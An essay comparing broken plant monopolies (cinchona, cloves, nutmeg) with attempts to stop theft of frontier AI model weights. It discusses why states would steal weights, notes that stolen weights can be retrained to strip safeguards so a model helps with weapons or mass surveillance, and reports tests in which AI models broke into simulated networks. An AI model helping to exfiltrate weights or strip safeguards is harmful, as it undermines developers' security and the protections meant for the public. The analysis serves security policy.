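# Smuggled crops and stolen model weights: what broken plant monopolies show about containing frontier AI

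## What is being compared

A strategic crop is a plant whose product a state or trading company depended on for revenue, health, industry or war, and therefore tried to control. Examples include clove, nutmeg, tea, rubber and cinchona, the Andean tree whose bark yields the malaria drug quinine. The holders relied on export bans, guards, secrecy or distance, but rivals still got living material out and grew it elsewhere.

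There is now a similar contest over artificial intelligence. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. The leading American companies and their government are trying to keep other countries from getting the weights, the file of numbers at the core of each model. For both crops and AI, containment means keeping seeds or weights from anyone the holder has not approved.

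### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how training sets these numbers. The network processes an example, and wherever the result is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next result a little better. A model's weights are the numbers left at the end of this process. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough computers can run the model.

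During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which post-training then makes useful, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Post-training takes less computing but much more human labour. The chips and data centres used for training are called compute.

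Inference is the process of running a question through a trained model's weights to produce an answer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, put the price at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process (a thousand tokens make about 750 words). Newer "reasoning" models need more computing for inference than their predecessors because they work through many intermediate steps before they answer. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

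RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models existing when its developer made it. Most companies at the frontier keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Publication cannot be undone, because deleting the weights from a hosting site does not remove the copies people have already made.

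### A costly file that copies cheaply

The most expensive training run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions today, roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart built on data from the research group Epoch AI. The full cost of producing a model's weights is higher, because the final run follows a long series of trials. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23 and 12 per cent of their research computing budgets on final runs. The error bars are wide, but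 all three companies spent most of their research computing money on work other than final runs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The resulting file is small. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which are 2.8 trillion numbers, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the download size as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per number. The file fits on an ordinary external hard drive and would take about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. The copy is exact and the original stays where it was, so nothing is missing after a theft.

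RAND draws a more hopeful conclusion from file size. Copying a terabyte costs little compared with training a model, but it stands out against an office's normal outbound traffic. RAND expects frontier models to keep growing, which would make unauthorised copies easier to spot or block.

Running the model is harder than copying it. According to RAND, a thief needs compute for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of the network) as well as the weights, though the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The technology site Notebookcheck gives an Nvidia server with 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory as an example of hardware that can load Kimi K3. The published file is slightly larger than that, so even one copy strains such a server, and a ministry or an army with thousands of users would need to run many copies at once.

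### Why a state would want the weights

The most obvious motive for stealing model weights is to avoid the cost of developing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels", and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a rival who steals them bypasses the underlying research and could wipe out years of technological advantage.

Holding a model's weights also brings independence. A customer who rents a model depends on the company that runs it and on that company's government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including allied governments. International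 access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. A state that holds the weights on its own machines cannot be cut off this way. It also avoids the developer's monitoring and can remove the developer's safeguards with a little further training, after which a model that refused to help design a weapon or sift a population's messages may stop refusing.

The most valuable model to steal may be one that has not been released. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines a company using such a model to make its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the leader.

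Banerjee is sceptical of several other motives, though, with reason. The weights reveal the architecture but little about the methods that produced them. A thief without a large stock of chips could not undercut the original developer by selling access. A third state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen copy, but it would get little for the money if free open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. A later RAND report also distinguishes weights from methods. A company can keep its weights in one place and guard them, but its know-how is spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads. Even so, Banerjee notes that an intruder who reaches the weights has probably collected many of the methods on the way. The value of a theft therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the stolen model is and on what else the thief took.

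### What made a plant monopoly possible

Most useful plants never had a single owner, and monopolies required special conditions. *Colonial Agriculture*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter, describes how Arab merchants, travellers and Sufis spent centuries carrying cotton, sugarcane and bananas out of India and China, and coffee and melons out of Africa.

A plant monopoly needed the plant, or at least the trade in it, to be confined to one region, and demand strong enough to make guarding it worthwhile. Tea met both conditions for British buyers. By 1800 it was easily the most popular drink in Britain, which bought it from China and could control neither the quality nor the price, according to the broadcaster GBH (2015). Cinchona met them too. The new Andean republics earned large profits from its bark and strictly limited the export of seeds and plants, according to Trees for Cities'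 *The weird and wonderful world of the plant hunters*, while the European powers wanted quinine from the bark for their armies and workers.

The holder of a plant monopoly could keep the groves, growers and harvest at home, but a few handfuls of seed or a crate of seedlings contained everything biologically necessary to grow the crop elsewhere. Climate gave the holder little protection, because Britain, France and the Netherlands all had colonies in the tropics. Distance gave more, because most specimens died on long sea voyages until sealed glass cases for live plants came into use in the nineteenth century. Model weights are computer files, so distance does not protect them in this way.

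Six crops supply the historical cases:

| Crop | Holder | Taker | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloves and nutmeg | Dutch East India Company | France | 1770 |
| Vanilla | Mexico | France | around 1820 |
| Tea | China | Britain | from 1848 |
| Cinchona | Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador and Colombia | Britain and the Netherlands | 1850s–1860s |
| Rubber | Brazil | Britain | 1876 |

"Taker" is meant as a neutral word, because people at the time disagreed about whether the taking was theft. Lucile Brockway's *Plant Imperialism* describes "subterfuges and downright illegalities" by collectors for Kew Gardens, the British botanical garden, in the cinchona and rubber transfers. By contrast, the South China Morning Post's *The great tea robbery* says that Robert Fortune, the plant hunter the East India Company sent for Chinese tea, would have thought that plants belonged to the world.

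Model weights correspond to the seed, compute and engineers to the land and growers, and the answers that customers buy to the bark, latex or dried spice. The United States and China correspond to the growing region. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. This concentration came from money, chips and electricity rather than the soil and rainfall behind the plant monopolies, and two countries hold it instead of one. China has frontier models of its own and is also the rival that American officials most fear will steal American ones.

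### Four assumptions and four views

Writers on AI controls usually cite more recent precedents. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss the American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which gave way as the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. They also discuss satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that Washington might switch off GPS led Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems. Crops are a more distant comparison, but we know whether the taker's plantations succeeded and when.

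The comparison can test assumptions about containing AI, but it proves nothing by itself. Brazil's loss of rubber, for example, is not evidence that anyone will steal model weights. A crop case is useful only if the crop's holder relied on a protection that holders of model weights also rely on, and if the reason that protection worked or failed still applies.

Efforts to contain frontier AI rely on four assumptions. The most basic is that the holder can guard the asset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the best of its time. RAND also sets out five security levels to show how much protection is needed against each kind of attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 5 December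 2026) covers a report that finds the two companies' defences insufficient against state-backed attackers.

Governments also assume that export law slows the spread. An export control is a legal ban or licence requirement on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign persons or countries. The United States first applied one to the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025 and withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

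Companies that sell access to their models assume that selling the product does not give buyers the means to reproduce it. That is true of cloves, which are dried flower buds and will not grow, but not of nutmegs, which are seeds. For AI, the worry is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without access to its weights. Some researchers have done this with as few as a thousand examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can bring a follower closer.

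Finally, containment assumes that rivals need a long time to catch up. Containment time runs from the start of exclusive possession to the first successful taking, and the catch-up lag runs from the taking to the point where the taker produces on competitive terms. With trees, the lag had a biological minimum because a cinchona grower waited more than ten years from planting to harvest. Model weights have no such minimum, and in early 2026 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests.

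People who weigh these assumptions differently arrive at four views of containment. The first is that containment fails because a determined state will get the seed or the file, so policy should plan for a world in which it already has. The second is that containment buys time, and the years gained justify the effort even though the monopoly eventually breaks. The third is that a stolen seed or file is not enough, because the taker also needs absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, people, facilities and money to turn it into working production. The fourth is that control belongs at a different bottleneck, such as processing and sale in the crop trades or advanced chips in AI. Some of these views are compatible. For example, a government could focus on controlling chips because it expects to lose the weights eventually.

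## Cinchona and the view that containment fails

The argument that containment fails starts from the idea that the holder has to stop every attempt to take the seed or the file, while a taker needs to succeed only once and can then multiply what it has. Cinchona is the crop that best fits this argument. Two European governments and a private trader spent more than a decade trying to get the tree out of the Andes, and most of what they collected died or was nearly worthless. Java still ended up growing almost all of the world's supply.

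Cinchona was valued for quinine, which two French chemists, Pierre Pelletier and Joseph Caventou, extracted from its bark in 1820 and which was the standard treatment for malaria by 1825, according to Cambridge University Library. All the bark came from wild trees, which collectors felled or stripped. In *Peruvian Bark* (1880), his account of the British expedition he led, Clements Markham reported that around Apolobamba in Bolivia no full-grown tree remained within eight or ten days' journey of villages that cinchona had once surrounded. By 1852 the government of India was spending £7,000 a year on quinine. *An historical geography of the Nilgiri cinchona plantations, 1860-1900* (Veale, 2010) traces the expedition to the rising cost and uncertainty of this supply.

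### What the republics guarded

Documents from the time suggest that the legal barrier to exporting cinchona was looser than popular accounts describe. Of these accounts, King's Collections' *Cultivating cinchona trees* says that Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru all prohibited the export of seeds, and Kerala Museum's *Travelling Plants Cinchona the Fever Tree* (2024) dates a ban on cinchona exports by Peru and Bolivia to the mid-1850s.

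Bolivia legislated often on cinchona, but its laws dealt with bark rather than live plants. From 1830 its governments tried limits on cutting, a five-year prohibition that they dropped early, export duties and a series of monopoly companies. One of these companies contracted to export 7,000 quintals (hundredweights) a year, but more than 20,000 arrived in the first year. In 1850 the bark trade supplied a fifteenth of the state's revenue. Peru had no ban on exporting the plants in 1860. When a customs officer held up Markham's collection that June, the finance minister overruled him because the trade regulations did not forbid the export. Markham reprinted the minister's written order. Ecuador banned the export of plants on 1 May 1861, four months after the British had shipped theirs.

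The trader Charles Ledger, whose seed turned out to matter most, wrote in 1881 that Bolivia had no law against taking out seeds or plants either. But he had seen private instructions from the prefect in La Paz telling local officials to prevent it, and officials had searched his luggage more than half a dozen times. Markham had a motive to show that he broke no law, but the minister's order is hard to explain away. Still, many people believed a ban existed. A newspaper in Arequipa complained that an Englishman had just shipped plants that everyone knew were banned from export.

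The people who lived off the bark did most of the guarding. Manuel Incra Mamani, the Bolivian bark cutter who later gathered seed for Ledger, told him that villagers secretly watched every stranger who entered the Yungas, the forested valleys on the eastern side of the Andes. Guides and servants had swapped collectors' seed for other seed or made it unable to germinate. Many believed that if cinchona took root in another country, their own trees would die. The case is therefore better evidence about local vigilance than about export law.

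### The Dutch attempt

In 1852 the Dutch colonial ministry sent Justus Hasskarl, a botanist who had run the gardens in Java, to Peru. In 1853 he collected seed in a stretch of forest where only inferior cinchona species grow. In September he reached the region of the calisaya, the species with the most quinine, a month after its seed had ripened.

Hasskarl went back in 1854 under the name José Carlos Müller. He gave a visiting card in that name to Juan de la Cruz Gironda, the governor of a border village, and asked him for plants. Gironda refused but introduced him to a Bolivian named Clemente Henriquez, who agreed to supply 400 calisaya plants for a fee and hired an Indian collector. When people in the forest villages found out, they threatened to cut off Henriquez's feet, and Henriquez had to settle elsewhere. Hasskarl reached Java in December with twenty glass cases of plants. The Dutch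 made him a Knight of the Netherlands Lion, although only two or three of the plants survived.

The seeds from 1853 grew into a hardy tree, which the botanists in Java misidentified twice. Hasskarl's successors multiplied it because it was easy to raise. At the end of 1860, 939,809 of Java's 947,205 cinchona plants belonged to this species. The Dutch chemist J. E. de Vry found only about 0.4 per cent of alkaloids, the group of fever-reducing compounds that includes quinine, in its bark. He found 5 per cent in bark from the trunk of a six-year-old calisaya in Java.

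### The British collections

Markham took on the British project in April 1859. He had travelled in the cinchona forests and spoke Spanish and Quechua, but nobody could tell him which species would do well in India. One authority thought the trees might stop producing quinine once they left the Andes. Markham proposed to collect every species known to commerce, with five agents working at the same time in regions from Bolivia to Colombia. He expected some of them to fail and resolved to keep trying if they did. Three collections went ahead in 1860.

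Markham himself went to Caravaya in southern Peru, where he and a gardener, John Weir, gathered 529 plants. On 11 May Gironda, who had refused Hasskarl, received an order from the mayor of Quiaca to arrest Markham and stop him from taking any plants. Gironda, by now Markham's host, wanted to throw most of the plants away. Markham left the next morning and got past a waiting party of opponents by showing a revolver, though its powder was damp. In Sandia people would hire him mules only for the trip to Crucero, where another opponent was waiting, until a local man arranged some in exchange for Markham's gun. Weir went to Crucero as a decoy while Markham crossed the mountains by compass, on a journey of nearly 300 miles to Arequipa. At the port, on the night before loading, somebody tried to bribe the watchman to bore holes in the cases and pour in boiling water.

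The plants left Peru in good health, and 207 were flourishing when they reached Southampton. They then crossed the Red Sea in temperatures of up to 107 degrees Fahrenheit, and all of them died. The plants that a third collector, Pritchett, took from northern Peru were also dead when they reached India, although his seeds sprouted.

Richard Spruce, a botanist who had spent years exploring the Amazon, was more successful in Ecuador, though he was ill for most of the work. He paid the owners of a forest 400 dollars to let him take as many seeds and plants of the red-bark tree, *Cinchona succirubra*, as he liked, as long as he took no bark. He gathered at least 100,000 seeds. His assistant Robert Cross raised cuttings and took 637 young plants downriver on a raft, and 463 of these reached India alive. The operation cost £857. Cross also collected seeds of another Ecuadorian species in the Loxa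 forests, and these reached southern India and Ceylon in February 1862, nine months after Ecuador's ban.

### Mamani's seed

Ledger had lived in Peru and Bolivia since 1836, trading in bark and alpaca wool, and Mamani had worked for him since 1843. In 1861 Ledger was in Australia, where he had taken a flock of alpacas, and he sent Mamani's son Santiago home with 200 Spanish dollars and an order for forty to fifty pounds of seed. The seed was to come from particular trees that he and Mamani had sat under on a journey ten years earlier. April frosts spoiled the fruit for several seasons, and Mamani kept cutting bark with his sons while he waited. He finally gathered seed from about fifty trees and carried it to Ledger at Tacna in Peru.

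Sources give different dates for the delivery. King's Collections gives 1861, and Cambridge University Library gives 1865. Ledger's own letter puts it at the end of May 1865, and Markham puts it that June. The 1861 date is probably that of Ledger's order.

They disagree more seriously about Mamani's death. According to King's Collections, the Bolivian government executed him. According to the Cambridge account, he was jailed, beaten and eventually starved to death. Markham wrote that the magistrate of Coroico seized him on a second seed-collecting trip, imprisoned him for about three weeks and had him beaten to make him name his buyer, and that Mamani died soon after his release. Ledger wrote only that Mamani "lost his life" while trying to get more seed in 1872–73. Neither Markham nor Ledger mentions an execution, and their accounts are consistent with each other. Markham does not date the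 arrest, but he credits Mamani with thirty years of service, which would have ended in about 1873 if counted from 1843.

Ledger is an imperfect witness, writing sixteen years after the delivery and with a grievance about money. The notes to another of his 1881 letters, *Charles Ledger to Ferdinand von Mueller*, point out that he cannot have read about Markham's mission in 1856, as he claimed, because Britain had not yet planned it. He had probably heard of Hasskarl's. Still, he and Markham deserve more trust than brief modern summaries on what happened to a man Ledger had known for three decades. Markham credited Ledger with resolving never again to send Indians on such dangerous work, but Ledger's own letter mentions losing a second helper, Poli, who was bringing him seed in 1877.

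Ledger never told Mamani the real reason he wanted the seed. He said it was for a remedy, and doubted that Mamani would have collected it for planting abroad, because "he was afraid of his own people."

No government had commissioned any of this. Ledger's brother George struggled to get anyone in London to look at the seed. The Dutch government eventually paid about £50 for half of it, and J. W. B. Money, a planter from the Nilgiri Hills in southern India, bought the rest for £50 on condition that 10,000 seeds germinated. The view that a determined state always gets the seed therefore needs adjusting. The Dutch had been determined in 1852, but in 1865 they only had to be willing to buy when a stranger offered them better seed than their own expedition had found.

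### Why the collections differed so much in value

The amount of quinine in cinchona bark varies between species, between varieties of one species and even between sides of the same trunk. It can't be judged by eye, so a collector learned what he had only when his trees were old enough for a chemist to test the bark. According to Cambridge University Library, the species first exported from South America generally yielded as little as 1.5 per cent quinine. Markham gave an average of 3.8 per cent for the best kinds of South American calisaya. Trees from Ledger's seed yielded up to 9.97 per cent by Markham's figures, and between 8 and 13.25 per cent by Cambridge's. A ton of bark costs much the same to grow, strip and ship however much quinine it contains, so a planter with Ledger's trees could make several times as much quinine for the same money.

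Markham ranked the red-bark tree above all others. Its bark was rich in alkaloids, but mainly in cinchonidine, a cheaper relative of quinine. The tree suited the purpose he cared about most, supplying cheap fever medicine in India, because cinchonidine also treats fever. The government plantations in Sikkim used their bark to make a cheap mixed medicine for the Indian population. The tree was much less suited to selling bark to quinine manufacturers, because doctors trusted quinine above the other alkaloids and buyers paid more for it.

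Local knowledge accounts for much of Ledger's advantage. Bolivian bark cutters recognised three varieties of calisaya and considered the richest to be the one whose leaves had scarlet undersides. Mamani took most of his seed from this kind. The European botanists, working from the shapes of leaves and seed capsules, could mistake a worthless tree for a good one, as Hasskarl did. Most of the collections depended on local people for access, such as Henriquez with his 400 plants, the man who found Markham his mules, and the landowners who sold Spruce the use of their forest for a season. Mamani supplied access and also knew which trees to choose.

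About 20,000 seeds germinated in Java and 7,000 plants survived. By 1874 there were 40,000 plants, and in 1881 Ledger read that the government's plantations had 707,670. Even more of the seed had germinated in India, so Britain had the rich variety too, but the Dutch did far more with it. By around 1930 Java was growing 97 per cent of the world's cinchona, and this supply was the basis of a Dutch-led quinine cartel.

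### Encryption and the argument about AI

People who hold the same view about AI usually point to the American encryption controls. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Companies could generally export only weakened versions. Web browsers for foreign customers, for example, used 40-bit keys, short enough that an eavesdropper with a modest number of computers could try them all.

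In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary email users strong encryption, and copies soon appeared on computers overseas. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and closed the case in early 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the export controls did not cover printed matter. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who could offer strong encryption, and in January 2000 the US government dropped most of the controls on commercial encryption.

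Woodward and Rogoyski apply a moderate form of the lesson to AI. They say frontier models are hard to control through legal mechanisms such as export controls, and they cite a Google memo, leaked in 2023, according to which the leading AI developers had no "moat" to keep competitors out. They assume that capability will spread, and they advise countries without a frontier developer to run models on their own machines, keep open-weight models as a hedge against losing access, and spend on basic cyber security. Most successful intrusions, they note, still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Their argument does not depend on anyone stealing weights, since companies such as Moonshot already publish theirs.

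The encryption precedent is not enough to support the stronger claim that a determined state will also get the weights a company keeps secret. The American government was trying to restrict software whose mathematics was already public, whereas the weights of a closed model are secret, and somebody has to break in or persuade an employee to hand them over. In this respect they are closer to the calisaya trees. Encryption is the better guide to what happens once copies are in circulation. The export controls also had some effect. Much of the software that Americans exported in the 1990s remained weak, and an intelligence agency might think that worth several years of trouble.

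Cinchona suggests another reason for pessimism about weights. The Dutch took years to discover that nearly all their trees were worthless, and the Andean republics lost very little in that time. But someone who steals a model can test its abilities as soon as it is running, and can try to steal a better one if it disappoints.

### The failed expeditions

Most attempts to transplant cinchona failed, and a defender of containment could take this as evidence that guarding works. The failures extend beyond the Hasskarl and Markham expeditions. The French explorer La Condamine tried and failed to take the tree out in 1737, according to Chest of Books' *Cinchona*. In 1852 the British Foreign Office asked its consuls for plants and seeds. The consul-general in Peru replied that the jealousy of the people made success impossible. His colleague in Quito sent a box of plants, which died soon after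 the voyage to England. Another consignment, of seeds, reached Calcutta but never germinated. In 1853 the tea collector Robert Fortune brought six calisaya plants raised in Britain to Calcutta in good condition, but they died through carelessness on the way to Darjeeling.

Most of these losses came from heat, delay and bad handling, or from collectors picking the wrong species or coming in the wrong month, and had little to do with guards. Weights face no such hazards in transit. More importantly, neither government gave up after failing. John Forbes Royle, the British official who had pressed for the project since 1839, died in 1857 without seeing any result, and the expedition that succeeded left two years later. The seeds Cross sent from the Pitayó forests of Colombia in 1863 did not germinate after a long delay in transit. He returned, and the fifty-five packets he sent in 1869 grew.

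Persistence matters because the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-ten chance each time, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success and twenty-two give 90 per cent. Even a good defence that stops nine attempts out of ten therefore loses to an opponent who can afford to keep trying. Spruce's collection cost £857, and in AI an attempt may become very cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in March 2026 that a full attempt by an AI model to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. In July, British and American government testers gave models a simulated network with weak defences. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got all the way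 through once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A leading AI company's network should be much harder to enter, but an attacker who can make many attempts does not need a large *p*.

The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that attempts are independent. Defenders learn from each attempt. Hasskarl's purchase put the Caravaya villages on their guard, and six years later Markham faced an arrest order there and had to abandon his plan to return for seed in August. An AI company that detects an intrusion can likewise close the route the intruder used. Takers learn too, and Spruce spent the summer of 1859 finding out which forests the bark collectors had already emptied. Containment could hold if the defenders learned faster than the takers, or if the attempts used up the takers' money or patience. The Andean villagers did learn, and some later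 collectors suffered badly for it. But when Mamani died in the attempt to bring out a second supply, thousands of trees from the first were already growing in Java, beyond the reach of Bolivian officials.

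## Cloves, nutmeg and the view that containment buys time

Once cinchona was growing in Java, Bolivia could not remove it. Two centuries earlier, the Dutch East India Company had a similar problem with clove trees on islands it did not control, and it sent fleets to cut them down. The Company eventually lost its monopolies on cloves and nutmeg, but each lasted more than a century. Among the crop trades, they are the best support for the view that containment buys time.

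People who think containment buys time can accept most of the argument from cinchona. They expect the seeds or the model weights to get out eventually, and they judge guards and laws by how long these delay it.

### The conquest of Banda

Cloves and nutmeg come from trees native to Maluku, a group of islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. Mace is the covering around the nutmeg seed. Europe's nutmeg came from the Banda Islands, which cover a total of 172 square kilometres. *Slavery and the perkeniersstelsel on the Banda Islands in the 1690's* (Berends, 2020) calls them the only place on earth where nutmeg trees grew when Europeans arrived. That may be too strong, because a French expedition later collected nutmeg saplings on Halmahera, hundreds of kilometres to the north.

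The Company began with treaties. In 1607 it promised to protect the Sultan of Ternate, the formal ruler of much of Maluku, in return for the exclusive right to buy his subjects' cloves. It made similar agreements in Banda and on the island of Ambon. But the Company paid low, fixed prices, and growers went on selling to English and Asian traders. *Spice War* (Mostert 2023), a history of the Company's campaigns in the region, describes a dispute among its officials over what to do. Laurens Reael thought that too strict a monopoly would turn the Company's allies against it. Jan Pieterszoon Coen had little faith in local rulers and wanted enough ships and soldiers to enforce the treaties. The directors made Coen governor-general, and in early 1621 he took the largest force the Company had yet assembled to Banda, with fifteen large ships, thirty-nine small ones and 1,655 men.

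After several days of fighting, Coen's troops held half of Lontor, the largest island. Coen suspected the Bandanese chiefs of plotting a surprise attack and arrested forty-seven of them. Three died under interrogation, and the Company's Japanese mercenaries executed the rest. Many islanders had retreated into the mountains, where the Company cut them off and waited for the rainy season to end. Thousands died there of hunger and disease. The Company deported about 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta, according to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor*. Berends gives a population of about 15,000 before the conquest and 1,000 survivors. The survivor count probably leaves out many who escaped by sea, since Company officials heard that ships from Makassar, a port on Sulawesi, had picked up some 1,500 refugees.

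The Company confined nutmeg growing to three of the islands, totalling 46 square kilometres. It divided the land into plots and assigned them to former employees, who forced enslaved people to work them, at first twenty to thirty per plot. The planters could sell only to the Company. In 1641 it sold nutmeg in the Netherlands for more than fifty times what it had paid, while pepper sold for less than three times its purchase price. The Company also treated nutmegs with lime before sale so that buyers could not plant them.

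### Cutting down the clove trees

Cloves were much harder to control than nutmeg because the trees grew on steep, forested islands with long coastlines. Coen's methods also made control harder at first. Company ships hunted the Asian traders who brought rice and cloth to Ambon, and the news from Banda frightened the clove growers into turning to the Sultan of Gowa, who ruled Makassar, for protection. In May 1624 the governor of Ambon reported about twenty junks from Makassar at a single village, with more than five hundred armed men. By the following year the Company could not get enough cloves even for its trade within Asia, and its shipments to Europe were dwindling.

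In 1625 the Company used a visiting war fleet to attack Hoamoal, a peninsula of Seram, north of Ambon, where many of the independent growers lived. Its men reported cutting about 65,000 clove trees. Nine years later the Company tried to lower the price of cloves in Europe, as the governor-general in Batavia had suggested. The directors paid shareholders their dividends in cloves, which flooded the Amsterdam market. By 1641 the price in Makassar had fallen from 300 rials to 100 per bahar (about 550 pounds), and fewer traders thought the voyage worth the risk.

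An uprising in 1651 drove the Company out of almost all its posts on Hoamoal and the neighbouring islands. Arnold de Vlaming, the commander sent to put it down, saw an opportunity to "do what could otherwise never have been legally done" and eradicate every clove tree outside Company territory. His troops also destroyed the sago palms that people depended on for food. Hoamoal had held more than 10,000 people two decades earlier, but by 1656 it was nearly empty. The Company dispersed the remaining inhabitants among households on Ambon and declared the peninsula an "eternal wasteland". According to *An anti-factory?*, CAPASIA's article on the Company's post at Ternate, De Vlaming told the rulers of northern Maluku that they could destroy their own clove trees and receive a yearly payment, or the Company would destroy the trees and pay them nothing.

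After that, people could legally grow cloves only on Ambon and three small islands beside it. *Amboyna*, an article in the 1823 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, describes how the rules worked there. Officials counted the trees once a year, and growers had to deliver the whole crop to the Company's stores on pain of death. Officials moved any young tree that sprang up by itself into the permitted gardens or cut it down. The governor toured the islands every October with soldiers and local chiefs, and the chiefs had to equip the boats at their own expense. Elsewhere in Maluku, fleets of oared war boats called hongi searched for hidden trees and stores of cloves.

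### What the monopoly cost and how long it lasted

By the early eighteenth century, keeping the trees out of northern Maluku cost the Company roughly 200,000 guilders a year in forts, garrisons, expeditions and payments to rulers. Ternate had almost no trade to offset this and showed a heavy loss in the Company's books, but the post existed to protect the gardens further south. In the six years to 1791, according to *Amboyna*, the Netherlands imported an average of 597,617 pounds of cloves a year, which sold for £155,129. At about eleven guilders to the pound sterling, the Ternate operation would have cost at most an eighth of that. The comparison is rough because the two figures are decades apart. It leaves out the cost of the Company's garrisons elsewhere, but also everything the Company earned from nutmeg.

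Containment worked well by the standards of plant monopolies. The French expedition of 1770 came 149 years after the conquest of Banda and 114 years after the end of De Vlaming's war. Berends writes that Banda remained the only place producing nutmeg on a large scale until the early nineteenth century. The Company's guards were only part of the reason. Nutmeg is also hard to establish in new places, and the Company's own attempts to grow it outside Banda failed, according to AramcoWorld's *Spice Migrations Nutmeg*.

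The monopoly also leaked throughout. In December 1655, when De Vlaming had almost won, Governor-General Joan Maatsuyker warned the directors against raising prices to offset the shortage caused by the destruction. He argued that high prices would give competitors a reason to search for unknown trees and to plant cloves where they had never grown. He suspected that the Company's noisy campaigns were already encouraging people to plant, and wrote that "preventing this everywhere is utterly impossible."

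### How the French and the British broke it

Pierre Poivre, a French botanist and administrator, spent much of his life trying to get spice plants away from the Dutch. Between 1749 and 1755 he brought twenty nutmeg seedlings to the Isle de France, now Mauritius, according to the encyclopedia entry *Poivre, Pierre*. French company directors and the head of the island's botanic garden did all they could to ruin the work, and he went home to France. In 1766 the French government asked him to return as intendant, the island's chief civil administrator, which allowed him to send ships himself.

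Two of them reached Maluku in 1770. Mostert puts Poivre aboard, but RSAS Mauritius' *Pierre Poivre* (2025) names Provost and d'Etchéverry as the commanders, and Poivre, as the serving intendant, probably stayed behind. The French first made for Maju, an uninhabited island that they had heard was full of spice trees and ignored by the Dutch, but a hongi fleet had recently destroyed the trees. On the coast of Seram they met a Dutchman with a grudge against the Company, who directed them to the island of Gebe. Its people disliked Company rule so much that they offered to become French subjects. They had no saplings but knew of some on Halmahera, and within days villagers there had brought about 400 nutmeg and 70 clove saplings out of the interior. The ships carried the saplings safely to the Isle de France. Ly-Tio-Fane's *Contacts between Schönbrunn and the Jardin du Roi at Isle de France* (1982)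 records a second consignment by way of Gebe in 1772.

The patrols had worked on Maju, but the French succeeded because they could go on to another island. They never had to get into Banda or Ambon. Having the plants did not bring immediate production, though. Brixius's *A hard nut to crack* traces the practical difficulties of growing nutmeg on the Isle de France, where people had to work out afresh how to raise it. Poivre's saplings went on to botanical gardens in other French colonies.

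Britain shipped out large numbers of saplings while it occupied Ambon and Banda, and Mostert considers this more consequential than Poivre's expeditions. Britain captured Ambon in 1796, during the wars with revolutionary France, returned it at the Peace of Amiens, took it again in 1810 and gave it back under the treaty of 1814. During the nineteenth century Zanzibar, off the coast of East Africa, became the world's main supplier of cloves, and Grenada in the Caribbean became a major grower of nutmeg. By the time the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace visited Maluku in the 1850s, people were growing nutmeg illegally on other islands there, according to Far Outliers' *Rise and Fall of the Nutmeg Monopoly* (2009).

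### What an AI developer has in common with the Company

The Company grew its spices on a few small islands, and an AI developer can keep its weights in even fewer places. The developer decides which machines hold a copy, and weights, unlike plants, don't spread on their own. But a model with many millions of users has to run in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. A developer can most easily keep a model in one place before release, which is also when a thief would gain most from it.

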